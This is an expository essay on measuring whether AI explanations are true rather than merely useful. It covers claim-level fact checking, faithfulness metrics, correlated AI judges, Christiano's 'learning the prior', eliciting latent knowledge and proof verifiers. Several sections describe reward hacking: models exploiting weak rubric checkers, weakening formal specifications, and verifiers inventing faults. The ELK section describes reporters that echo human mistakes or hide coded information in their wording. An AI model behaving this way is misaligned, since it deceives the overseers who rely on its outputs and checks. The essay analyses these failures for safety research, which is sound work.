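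Scoring explanations by whether they improve people's decisions is the most promising approach, but it requires someone to know the right answers, and the result depends on how often the model is wrong. In the study by Palod and colleagues, half of the answers were wrong by design. If 90% had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, one-sided arguments would have led to 71% correct judgements and two-sided ones to 66%. One-sided arguments overtake two-sided ones once more than about 64% of the answers are right. A developer who tests explanations on a mostly reliable model could therefore select the ones that make its errors hardest to spot. Measuring how often people reject wrong answers, separately from how often they accept right ones, would reveal this problem.

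Even that score doesn't require the explanation itself to be true, as with the random highlights that helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews.

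## Measuring truth separately from usefulness

A score that depends only on how well a recipient performs can't show whether an explanation is true. Someone has to check the explanation itself, and factual truth, validity and faithfulness each need a different kind of check.

### Checking facts claim by claim

Even the newest models need checking. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. The models were given the source document and still added claims it didn't support.

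A long explanation is rarely all true or all false, so researchers check it in pieces. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore (2023) was the first method to do this for long texts. Typically, a language model splits the text into short claims, a search finds evidence for each one, and a person or another model checks whether the evidence supports it. The factual score is the share of claims that are supported.

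Splitting an explanation into separate claims can lose the causal link between them. Take the sentence "Britain is warmer in July than in January because the Earth's distance from the sun changes during the year." Both halves are true, but the explanation is false. The Earth is farthest from the sun in July, and Britain is warmer then because the Northern Hemisphere tilts towards the sun. If the splitter drops the word "because", the explanation scores 100%. The list should also include the claim that the change in distance causes the warmth. That lowers the score to 67%, which is still too high for an explanation whose main point is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which one refuted part refutes the whole statement, and this suits explanations better than an average.

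Hand checks suggest that language models otherwise split text into claims fairly well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports one misstated claim in 410, plus 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, but five slightly changed the meaning. When the meaning changes, a checker may confirm a true statement that the original text didn't make, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Splitting still seems worthwhile. In the CREDENCE experiments, it raised the accuracy of verdicts by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims, though by only 0.2 on claims that were already simple.

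The verdicts are less reliable than the splitting. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three AI judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims, depending on the judge and the annotator. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports only 69% agreement between people and the automatic checker VeriScore. The kappa was 0.27, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Both figures may be too high, because the people relied mainly on the same search results as VeriScore.

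Evidence that an explanation is true has to come from a source that the selection can't influence. A rule about logic puzzles will nearly always hold for the puzzles used to select it. The program that generates the puzzles, or a new set from a different author, is a better source. The model that wrote the explanation shouldn't judge whether it's true either. *CAAFC* (2026) had a similar problem because it used the same models to clean its test data and to check facts in the test. Three people therefore compared the evidence in a sample of the disputed cases without knowing where it came from.

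### Claims that resist checking

Some claims are impossible to check, such as one about what the author of a puzzle was thinking. People also don't agree well on which claims are worth checking. In the study of scientific claims, pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant field reached a kappa of at most 0.43 on this question.

Suppose an explanation contains ten claims, of which five are true, two are false and three are impossible to check. Of the seven that can be checked, 71% are true. But the share of all ten that are true could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, and a careful researcher would report that range. If only the 71% were reported, a search that replaced false claims with vague ones would seem to make explanations truer.

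Over-broad rules are a different problem because the verdict depends on how literally the judge reads them. In the audit of search tools, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the label "overstated" more strictly. It helps to record both whether a rule is true as written and how often it holds in a named set of cases. The rule about logic puzzles might hold for 95% of the puzzles used in the search but only 60% of a later set.

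### Checking the steps

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether each step follows, as the arithmetic checker did when it caught a trace counting manatees as organs. For ordinary prose, someone first has to translate the argument into a formal language. Suppose someone explains that Maria gets a free vaccination because she is 70 and a clinic's patients over 65 get one. A formal checker will reject this because it doesn't establish that Maria is a patient at the clinic, which a human reader would probably assume without noticing.

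If the translator fills it in too, the checker will approve an argument that the text doesn't contain. The checker also can't verify whether the clinic has such a policy, so the premises still need a factual check.

Checking the steps of a reasoning trace doesn't measure its faithfulness. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) mapped which steps in a trace depended on which earlier ones. Features of these maps were hardly better than chance at identifying the traces that experts had labelled unfaithful.

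### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be more consistent, describes a direct test of faithfulness. The experimenter rewrites the question to change the factor that a trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the trace implies. If a model refuses a loan and gives a missed payment as the reason, the experimenter removes the missed payment and asks again.

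As with planted hints, some answers may change no matter what the experimenter alters, so the test needs a control, such as changing the applicant's phone number.

Even with a control, the result depends on what the experimenter changes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, an invented lender's model gives each application a refusal score that starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.6 if the applicant has missed at least one payment and by 0.2 if they have just changed jobs. An applicant with a recent missed payment, an old missed payment and a new job scores 0.9.

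| Stated reason | Score with only this factor | Score with this factor removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| New job | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the stated reason is kept, and it favours the recent missed payment. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the stated reason is removed. It favours the new job, because removing the recent missed payment changes nothing while the old missed payment is still on the record.

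Both results are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures should depend on what the explanation is for. In the United States, for example, lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant who wants to know what single change would lower the score needs the second measure.

### Do the faithfulness measures work?

To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers need cases where they already know the real reason for a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by teaching models false facts. One copy of a model learns that Berlin is the capital of France, and another learns that London is. Both should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should score the explanation that mentions Berlin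 above the one that mentions London.

None of the seven measures tested significantly beat the 50% baseline in all eight combinations of two models and four tasks. The most reliable measure, which rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, beat the baseline in five. Another measure, which replaces the reasoning with filler symbols, favoured the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other on the same task.

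These results have two weaknesses. In one of the tasks, the false facts often failed to take hold, so the supposedly faithful explanation may not have been faithful. Two measures, including a version of simulatability, scored below 8% everywhere, partly because they give each explanation only a pass or a fail and the calculation counts a tie as a failure.

Other researchers have relied on expert judgement. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four models. Nobody can observe the reasoning inside a model, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. They labelled 185 of the 790 traces with right answers unfaithful.

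Angdembay and colleagues used a later release of these labels to test a common measure of faithfulness, which removes one step of a trace at a time. The more the probability of the answer changes, the higher the trace scores. Given one faithful and one unfaithful trace, the measure scored the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that a model that has solved a problem can still work out the answer when a step is missing, while a model that is justifying an answer it was given may depend more on the text.

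An AI judge that read the traces ranked such pairs correctly 78% of the time. It did better when the model's answer was right (83%) than when it was wrong (68%). But a judge that just assumed every wrong answer comes with unfaithful reasoning would get about 70%, counting ties as half.

The expert labels may not be a good standard for faithfulness. About 58% of the traces that Shen's team labelled unfaithful got that label for gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which are mostly failures of validity, so the AI judge may have done well partly by spotting bad arguments. The labels are also unstable, since the later release counts 107 unfaithful traces among 789 right answers.

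Angdembay and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on these labels. They took questions a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the traces that switched to it without mentioning the hint. The step-removal measure again usually scored the wrong traces higher, ranking only 39% of pairs correctly for one model and 25% for another. This isn't fully independent confirmation, because the comparison traces came from problems the model could solve unaided, where removing a step should matter little.

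Whether faithfulness goes with accuracy also depends on the measure. In the later release of the expert labels, 69% of unfaithful traces came with wrong answers. Admoni and colleagues compared the words that influenced an answer with those that influenced its explanation, and found almost no difference in faithfulness between right and wrong answers. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one measure doesn't always improve the others.

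Researchers who look inside a model still need to intervene on it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a reasoning trace. They then deleted the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Traces with above-median overlap had an above-median fall 54% of the time, compared with 50% for traces in general. Similar concepts can therefore be active in both cases without contributing much to the answer.

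For now, the most defensible approach is to change the specific reason the explanation gives, predict the effect beforehand, and report exactly what changed. Shen and colleagues found that interventions are informative only when they alter a step the answer depends on, which is easier to arrange in mathematics than in general knowledge questions.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

People can't read every explanation, so AI judges often decide whether claims are true. Asking several judges helps less than it seems to if they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of independent judges:

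effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were worth about 1.4.

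The effective number measures how much independent evidence the judges provide, not how often their majority is right. Combining eleven strong and weak judges raised the effective number to 3.8, but their majority was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. These judges were choosing the better of two responses, so the correlations may differ when judges check facts.

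Using a judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are accurate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, strong judges from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built to answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, and finds that both kinds make mistakes in the same places. One possible cause is that both read scope and negation too literally, which would affect how they judge over-broad rules.

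An explainer and a judge trained on similar text may have learned the same false claim. The judge will then approve the explainer's mistake, and a second AI judge may well do the same. Someone needs to check a sample of the verdicts against evidence that doesn't come from a model.

### Four versions of one explanation

These checks can establish that an explanation is true, but not whether its truth makes it useful. To test that, a researcher can give the recipient the same task under four conditions: with no explanation, with an irrelevant text of the same length, with the true explanation, and with a false twin that resembles the true one as closely as possible in everything but truth. The irrelevant text serves as a placebo, like the explanations of another week's electricity forecast.

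For the logic puzzles, the true version might state that most of them have definite answers but some don't. The false twin would state that all of them do. The irrelevant text could be about gardening. Suppose that 5% of the familiar puzzles have no definite answer, compared with 40% of a shifted set, so the true version is true of both. The scores below are invented:

| Version | Familiar puzzles | Shifted puzzles |
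|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 60 |
| Irrelevant text | 64 | 63 |
| False twin | 70 | 55 |
| True version | 72 | 71 |

The uplift of the true version is the sum of three differences:

uplift = (irrelevant − none) + (false twin − irrelevant) + (true − false twin)

On familiar puzzles, four of the 12 points come from having any text at all, six from what the twins share, such as the advice to keep working, and two from truth. A developer who saw only these results might reasonably conclude that truth hardly matters.

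On the shifted puzzles, the sum is 3 − 8 + 16 = 11. The true version is almost as useful as before, but the false twin now does worse than no explanation. Truth adds 16 points because many of these puzzles are of the type that the false rule gets wrong.

Shifted cases also greatly reduce the number of puzzles the experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70 and 72, a researcher would need about 8,000 puzzles for each version. For the difference between 55 and 71, about 140 would be enough. Giving every group the same puzzles would usually reduce both numbers.

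Dhaini and colleagues came close to this design. They tested prompts with no explanations, with matched explanations, and with explanations borrowed from a different task. Average accuracy was 0.03 to 0.11 lower with the borrowed explanations than with the matched ones, depending on the dataset. They didn't test false twins, so their results show that relevance matters but not how much of the benefit came from truth.

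### When the twins differ in more than truth

A false twin can easily differ from the true version in more than its truth. "All of these puzzles have definite answers" is false, but it is firmer than "most do, but some don't", and a model may follow firm instructions more closely. The two-point difference would then combine the benefit of truth with the disadvantage of softer wording.

One solution is to keep both sentences but change which one is true. Suppose the researcher generates another set in which every puzzle has a definite answer, making the firm sentence true and the softer one false. If the firm sentence scores 76 on this set and the softer one 66, the true sentence wins by 10 points, compared with 2 in the original set. The average of these two margins is 6 points, which is the benefit of truth. Half the difference between them is 4 points, which is the benefit of the firm wording.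 In the original comparison, the firm wording favored the false sentence and offset most of the benefit of truth. This calculation assumes that truth adds the same number of points in both sets.

That solution works only for tasks where the researcher controls the facts. For other tasks, it helps to write several twins with different errors and average the results. The twins should also be believable, because a recipient who ignores an absurd twin may score no better than one given the irrelevant text. Truth would then seem to be worth 8 points on the familiar puzzles, although most of that difference comes from content that a better twin would also have contained.

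### Plotting truth against uplift

The four-version design tests one explanation at a time. To find out whether a search favours truth, a researcher has to measure the truth and uplift of many candidates, including those the search rejected. Each candidate becomes a point on a chart, with uplift on the horizontal axis and the share of its claims that are true on the vertical axis.

Uplift should be measured on questions the search didn't use, so that lucky scores don't count. Random error also makes the correlation between uplift and truth look weaker than it is. On 100 questions, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the candidates' real uplifts vary by a similar amount, about half the variance in the measured uplifts is noise. A real correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.42, and errors in measuring truth would lower it further.

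To see the effect of stricter selection, the researcher next ranks the candidates by the search's own score and looks at the best half, the best tenth and the best hundredth. The average truth of each group is more informative than the correlation within it, which usually shrinks even when selection is working well. If average truth keeps rising as selection gets stricter, stricter selection favours truth. If it rises and then falls, the highest scores probably belong to exploits. A clearly negative correlation among the top candidates also suggests exploits.

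A judge's mistakes can hide most of the fall. Suppose the candidates are single claims, and that a judge accepts 90% of true ones and 20% of false ones. Among the ten highest scorers, however, the false claims are especially convincing, and the judge accepts 60% of them. With invented shares of true claims, the expected results are:

| Candidates kept | Actually true | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
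| All 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
| Best 100 | 70% | 72% |
| Best 10 | 30% | 69% |

Between the best 100 candidates and the best 10, the share that is true falls by 40 percentage points, but the share judged true falls by only about 3. A correction based on the judge's average error rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the errors are concentrated among the most useful falsehoods. People need to check the highest-scoring candidates separately, as well as a random sample of the rest. They also need more than one run of the search, because if 3 of 10 winners are true, the 95% confidence interval for the real share runs from about 7% to 65%.

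## Adding a truth requirement to the selection

If someone can measure whether an explanation is true, they can make truth one of the criteria for selecting it. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, proposed the most exact version of this idea, called "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

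### Belief plus fit

The proposal is to search for the text z that maximizes

log P(z) + sum of log P(y | x, z) over all labelled cases

P(z) is how probable people think the text z is before they see the data. Each x is a case, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person gives that label when assuming z is true. The sum measures how useful the text is, so ranking texts by the sum alone would give the same order as ranking them by uplift. The first term adds people's judgement of whether the text is true.

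*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes' rule. If the cases are independent, the probability of z given the data is proportional to P(z) times the product of P(y | x, z) over all cases, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The highest-scoring z is the text that people would think most probable if they could study every case themselves.

Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky is on snow. The people doing the labelling don't know the breeds, and they will later have to label photographs of huskies on grass. Suppose there are 10 labelled photographs, and someone who reads either of two texts gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. The probabilities here are invented:

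| Text | P(z) | log P(z) | Fit to 10 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −1.1 | −5.7 |
| "A husky is any dog on snow" | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −1.1 | −12.6 |

The two texts are equally useful on these photographs. The wolf text wins because people know that a breed doesn't depend on where the dog is standing.

The wolf text's head start of 6.9 is fixed, but differences in fit grow with the number of photographs. Suppose people confuse huskies with other wolf-like dogs, so that readers of the wolf text give the correct label a probability of only 0.8. The snow text then gains about 0.12 per photograph and takes the lead at the 59th, and more photographs of the same kind would increase that lead. A third text, "A husky looks like a wolf, and in this set every husky is on snow", would beat both if the search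 found it, since it is believable and at least as useful as the snow text.

People can't judge every text in a large search, so the proposal trains models to imitate their judgements and keeps retraining those models on the texts under consideration. People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and another model learns to label the rest. That model only has to imitate people on more photographs of the same kind, because people have already dealt with the change from huskies on snow to huskies on grass.

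A simpler scheme would reward a model for correct labels and penalize it for explanations that sound suspicious. But the model could label photographs by the snow in them and write about fluffy coats, and nothing in the reward would connect the two. It would then fail on photographs taken on grass, and its explanation would give no warning. In Christiano's scheme, the reader has only the photograph and z, so a text about coats scores well only if it helps people recognise coats.

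### Objections to using belief as the test

P(z) measures what people believe, which may be false. Most geologists of Wegener's time would have given a low probability to a text saying that continents move. Data can overcome a low P(z), but a popular falsehood starts with an advantage, as the wolf text did. A defender can reply that nobody has a better starting point than people's best judgement, which seems right, but it makes the first term a test of plausibility rather than truth.

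A capable model's knowledge, written out, might also fill a library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a reader may need only a small part of z to make one prediction, but P(z) has to be judged for z as a whole. If z contains 1,000 claims, there are 499,500 pairs of claims that could contradict each other, and a reader who checks the claims one at a time could miss such a contradiction.

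Barnes suggests replacing much of the text with a neural network with labelled parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The labels could be wrong. A snow detector labelled as a husky detector would do just as well on the original photographs, so people would have to notice that it responds without any signal from ears, tail or coat. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano later came to think that z would have to reflect the structure of an ordinary trained network. Barnes said in an interview that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

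A text can also raise P(z) by being persuasive. A search through thousands of wordings will find whatever persuades people, and it may also find texts that the imitating model wrongly predicts people will believe. Retraining the model helps with the wrong predictions but not with texts that really do persuade people.

### Reporting what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To predict that video, the model must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses this information to answer questions such as whether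 the diamond is still there.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contrasts two reporters. The direct translator answers from what the predicting model represents, while the human simulator gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened, and those are the only cases people can label reliably. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so selection favours the reporter that repeats people's mistakes.

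This makes the objection about persuasion more serious, because the reporter can succeed without any skill at persuading, just by agreeing with the judge. Better-informed judges would label more cases correctly, but a simulator could then predict what they would believe.

It also adds to the objection about size. Suppose the search finds z and people can use all of it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best description for predicting the video might not include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. People could predict the video from it but couldn't tell whether the diamond was in the room.

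The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes one popular strategy, which was to reward the reporter if its answers helped another AI with a task such as guessing the predicting model's internal state. This strategy selects for usefulness in the hope of getting truth. It can fail because the reporter can pass information through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The other AI would learn the code, just as a reconstructor could learn that "cats" means dogs. Removing variation in wording and requiring consistent answers would make such codes harder to use, though the Center could still imagine cases where they worked.

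These are worst-case arguments, in which a failure only has to be possible. They show that agreement with people can't rule out a human simulator, but they leave open whether ordinary training produces one.

### Rewards for valid proofs

In mathematics, a reader can check each step of a proof, which is a better test than belief. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to verify proofs. The model lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fatally flawed. In training, it received a higher reward the closer its score was to an expert's.

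At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured that improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write criticism that the meta-verifier rates highly.

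The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward, if it follows the required format, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores well if it agrees with the verifier and the faults it lists are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect gets 0. If it reports the proof's faults instead, it can get 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

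For the hardest problems, the model revised a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, they gave the model 118 points out of 120. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, while on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. The highest scores therefore seem to have gone mostly to valid proofs, even after heavy selection. Shao and colleagues don't report how the model would have done without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much the meta-verifier contributed.

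*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a verifier with a meta-verifier, and accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. On proofs kept out of training, this method scored 82.1 on a version of F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5. Requiring a proof to pass every check also means rejecting more correct proofs. If a correct proof passes each check 97% of the time, and the checks are independent, it passes all eight only 78% of the time.

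A proof checker such as Lean can also supply the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of an ordinary written proof with a formal version, has Lean check the formal version, and uses the result to label the written step. Verifiers trained on labels from 10,634 proofs picked correct proofs of Olympiad-level problems more often than chance, while a verifier trained on an older set of step labels stayed close to chance. The labels are reliable only to the extent that each formal version matches its written step.

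Formal checking can also go wrong if the model can change what it has to prove. Suppose a program must take a list and return the same items in sorted order. If the model weakens the requirement to "the returned list is sorted", a program that always returns an empty list passes. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares the submitted requirement with the original. It gives a lower score to a proof that succeeds only because the requirement was weakened than to a partial proof of the original requirement.

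### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Most lessons that agents write for themselves have no proof to check. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, test each lesson before an agent stores it. The lesson must state when it applies, what to do, what should happen as a result and how to check. The agent then tries it on three sets of tasks:

- 8 where the lesson should help
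- 16 chosen to expose an over-broad lesson, such as tasks that look similar but need different behaviour
- 16 that the agent could already solve

The agent keeps the lesson if it raises the average score on the first set by at least 3 percentage points, fails at most 5% of the tasks in the second, and lowers the average on the third by no more than 1 point. The second set has 16 tasks, so one failure is 6.25% and the lesson has to pass them all. Even so, a lesson that fails 10% of such tasks would pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

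One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This lesson raised the score on the first set by 10.4 points but led to failures on 3 of the 16 tasks in the second, including requests to create another event. The system then limited the lesson to cases where exactly one event matches and the user wants to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, and those three failures no longer occurred.

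Tang and colleagues count a stored lesson as harmful if it makes the agent do worse on separate tasks:

| Method | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|
| All three tests | 3.6% |
| An AI judge replaces the task checkers | 9.4% |
| No tests for over-broad lessons | 10.6% |

ACE, an earlier system that adds to its instructions as it works, had a rate of 7.9%. The stricter selection didn't reduce performance. Agents completed 39.8% of one set of web tasks with all the tests and 37.4% without the tests for over-broad lessons.

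The three tests measure usefulness over a wider range of cases, not truth. The lesson "The site loses your work unless you sort the list first" would pass if sorting always helped, even if the site never lost anything. A true lesson would fail if it made no difference. The tests help meet two of the conditions for an acceptable fiction, since they give the lesson a stated range and some evidence about errors within it, but they don't show whether the lesson is false.

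### A score, a threshold or an audit

Developers can use a measure of truth in three ways. They can add it to the usefulness score, reject every explanation below some level of truth, or select without it and use it afterwards as an audit. Suppose a search produces three explanations:

| Explanation | Uplift in points | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% |
| B | 8 | 95% |
| C | 3 | 100% |

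With a combined score, enough uplift can always make up for false claims. If complete truth earns 10 points, A wins with 18 (12 for uplift and 6 for truth), against 17.5 for B and 13 for C. If it earns 20 points, B wins with 27, but A would win again if further searching raised its uplift from 12 to 16.

With a threshold of 90%, the search picks B no matter how much A's uplift rises. But B's main claim can still be false, and a writer could get such an explanation over the threshold by adding trivial true claims. A threshold of 100% prevents this, but the search then picks C and loses 5 points of uplift. With an audit, the search still picks A, and the developer then learns that 40% of its claims are false, which protects truth only if the developer is willing to discard A.

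Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared a graded reward with an all-or-nothing one. The graded reward was the share of an answer's claims that retrieved web documents supported. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and the documents, and 0 otherwise. A third reward was an AI judge's rating of general quality. They used each to train Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model:

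| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The preference score comes from AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers in place of human readers. The graded reward made answers truer but much less appealing, because the model learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with vague, trivially true statements. The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors further and lowered the preference score by less than a point.

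The two rewards also differed in whether they measured support or contradiction, and in whether they scored claims separately or the answer as a whole. Turning the graded score into pass or fail at 50% didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from judging the whole answer and rewarding it only if it was entirely correct. Neither truth reward included usefulness. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept the answers useful, and when that penalty was too weak, the all-or-nothing reward produced very short, uninformative answers.

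### What truth cost

In the same experiment, all-or-nothing training reduced wrong answers much more than correct ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model could answer "I don't know". We calculate from the published rates that training left it with about 2 fewer correct answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it gave about 5 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

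Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn 0, the model scores slightly lower on both sets after training than before. It scores higher on both if a wrong answer loses even a quarter of a point.

Most of the claims the model dropped from its long answers were false. Its biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

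### When the measure of truth becomes the target

Once training rewards a measure of truth, the writer can improve its score by exploiting errors in the measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with medical and scientific questions. Training rewarded answers that an AI checker judged to meet a list of criteria. A separate panel of AI judges also scored the answers, but its scores did not affect the training.

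With a weak checker, which agreed with the panel on 76–82% of decisions before training, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger checker, with 92% agreement, narrowed the gap, though the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the checker had newly accepted. The criteria covered more than truth, but the same thing can happen with any imperfect check.

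A perfect proof checker doesn't remove the problem if a model can also earn reward for output that hasn't passed the check. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that compile but fail verification, so a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean more verified programs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward for claiming that a statement can be derived, with no proof required. Suppose this claim earns 0.5 points and a checked refutation earns 1. A model that can refute only 30% of the false statements it sees will average 0.3 points on them by attempting refutations and 0.5 by claiming they can be derived.

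An audit kept out of training avoids this pressure, as the separate panel did. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a task where the audit can be exact. A model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, and the training reward checks only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair correct gets full reward, but the researchers can see that it is wrong because they also check the other five.

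The audit stays independent only if nobody uses it for selection. A developer who repeats the training until a run passes may accept a bad run that passed by luck. To prevent this, the developer would have to use new cases for each audit and report how many runs failed before one passed.
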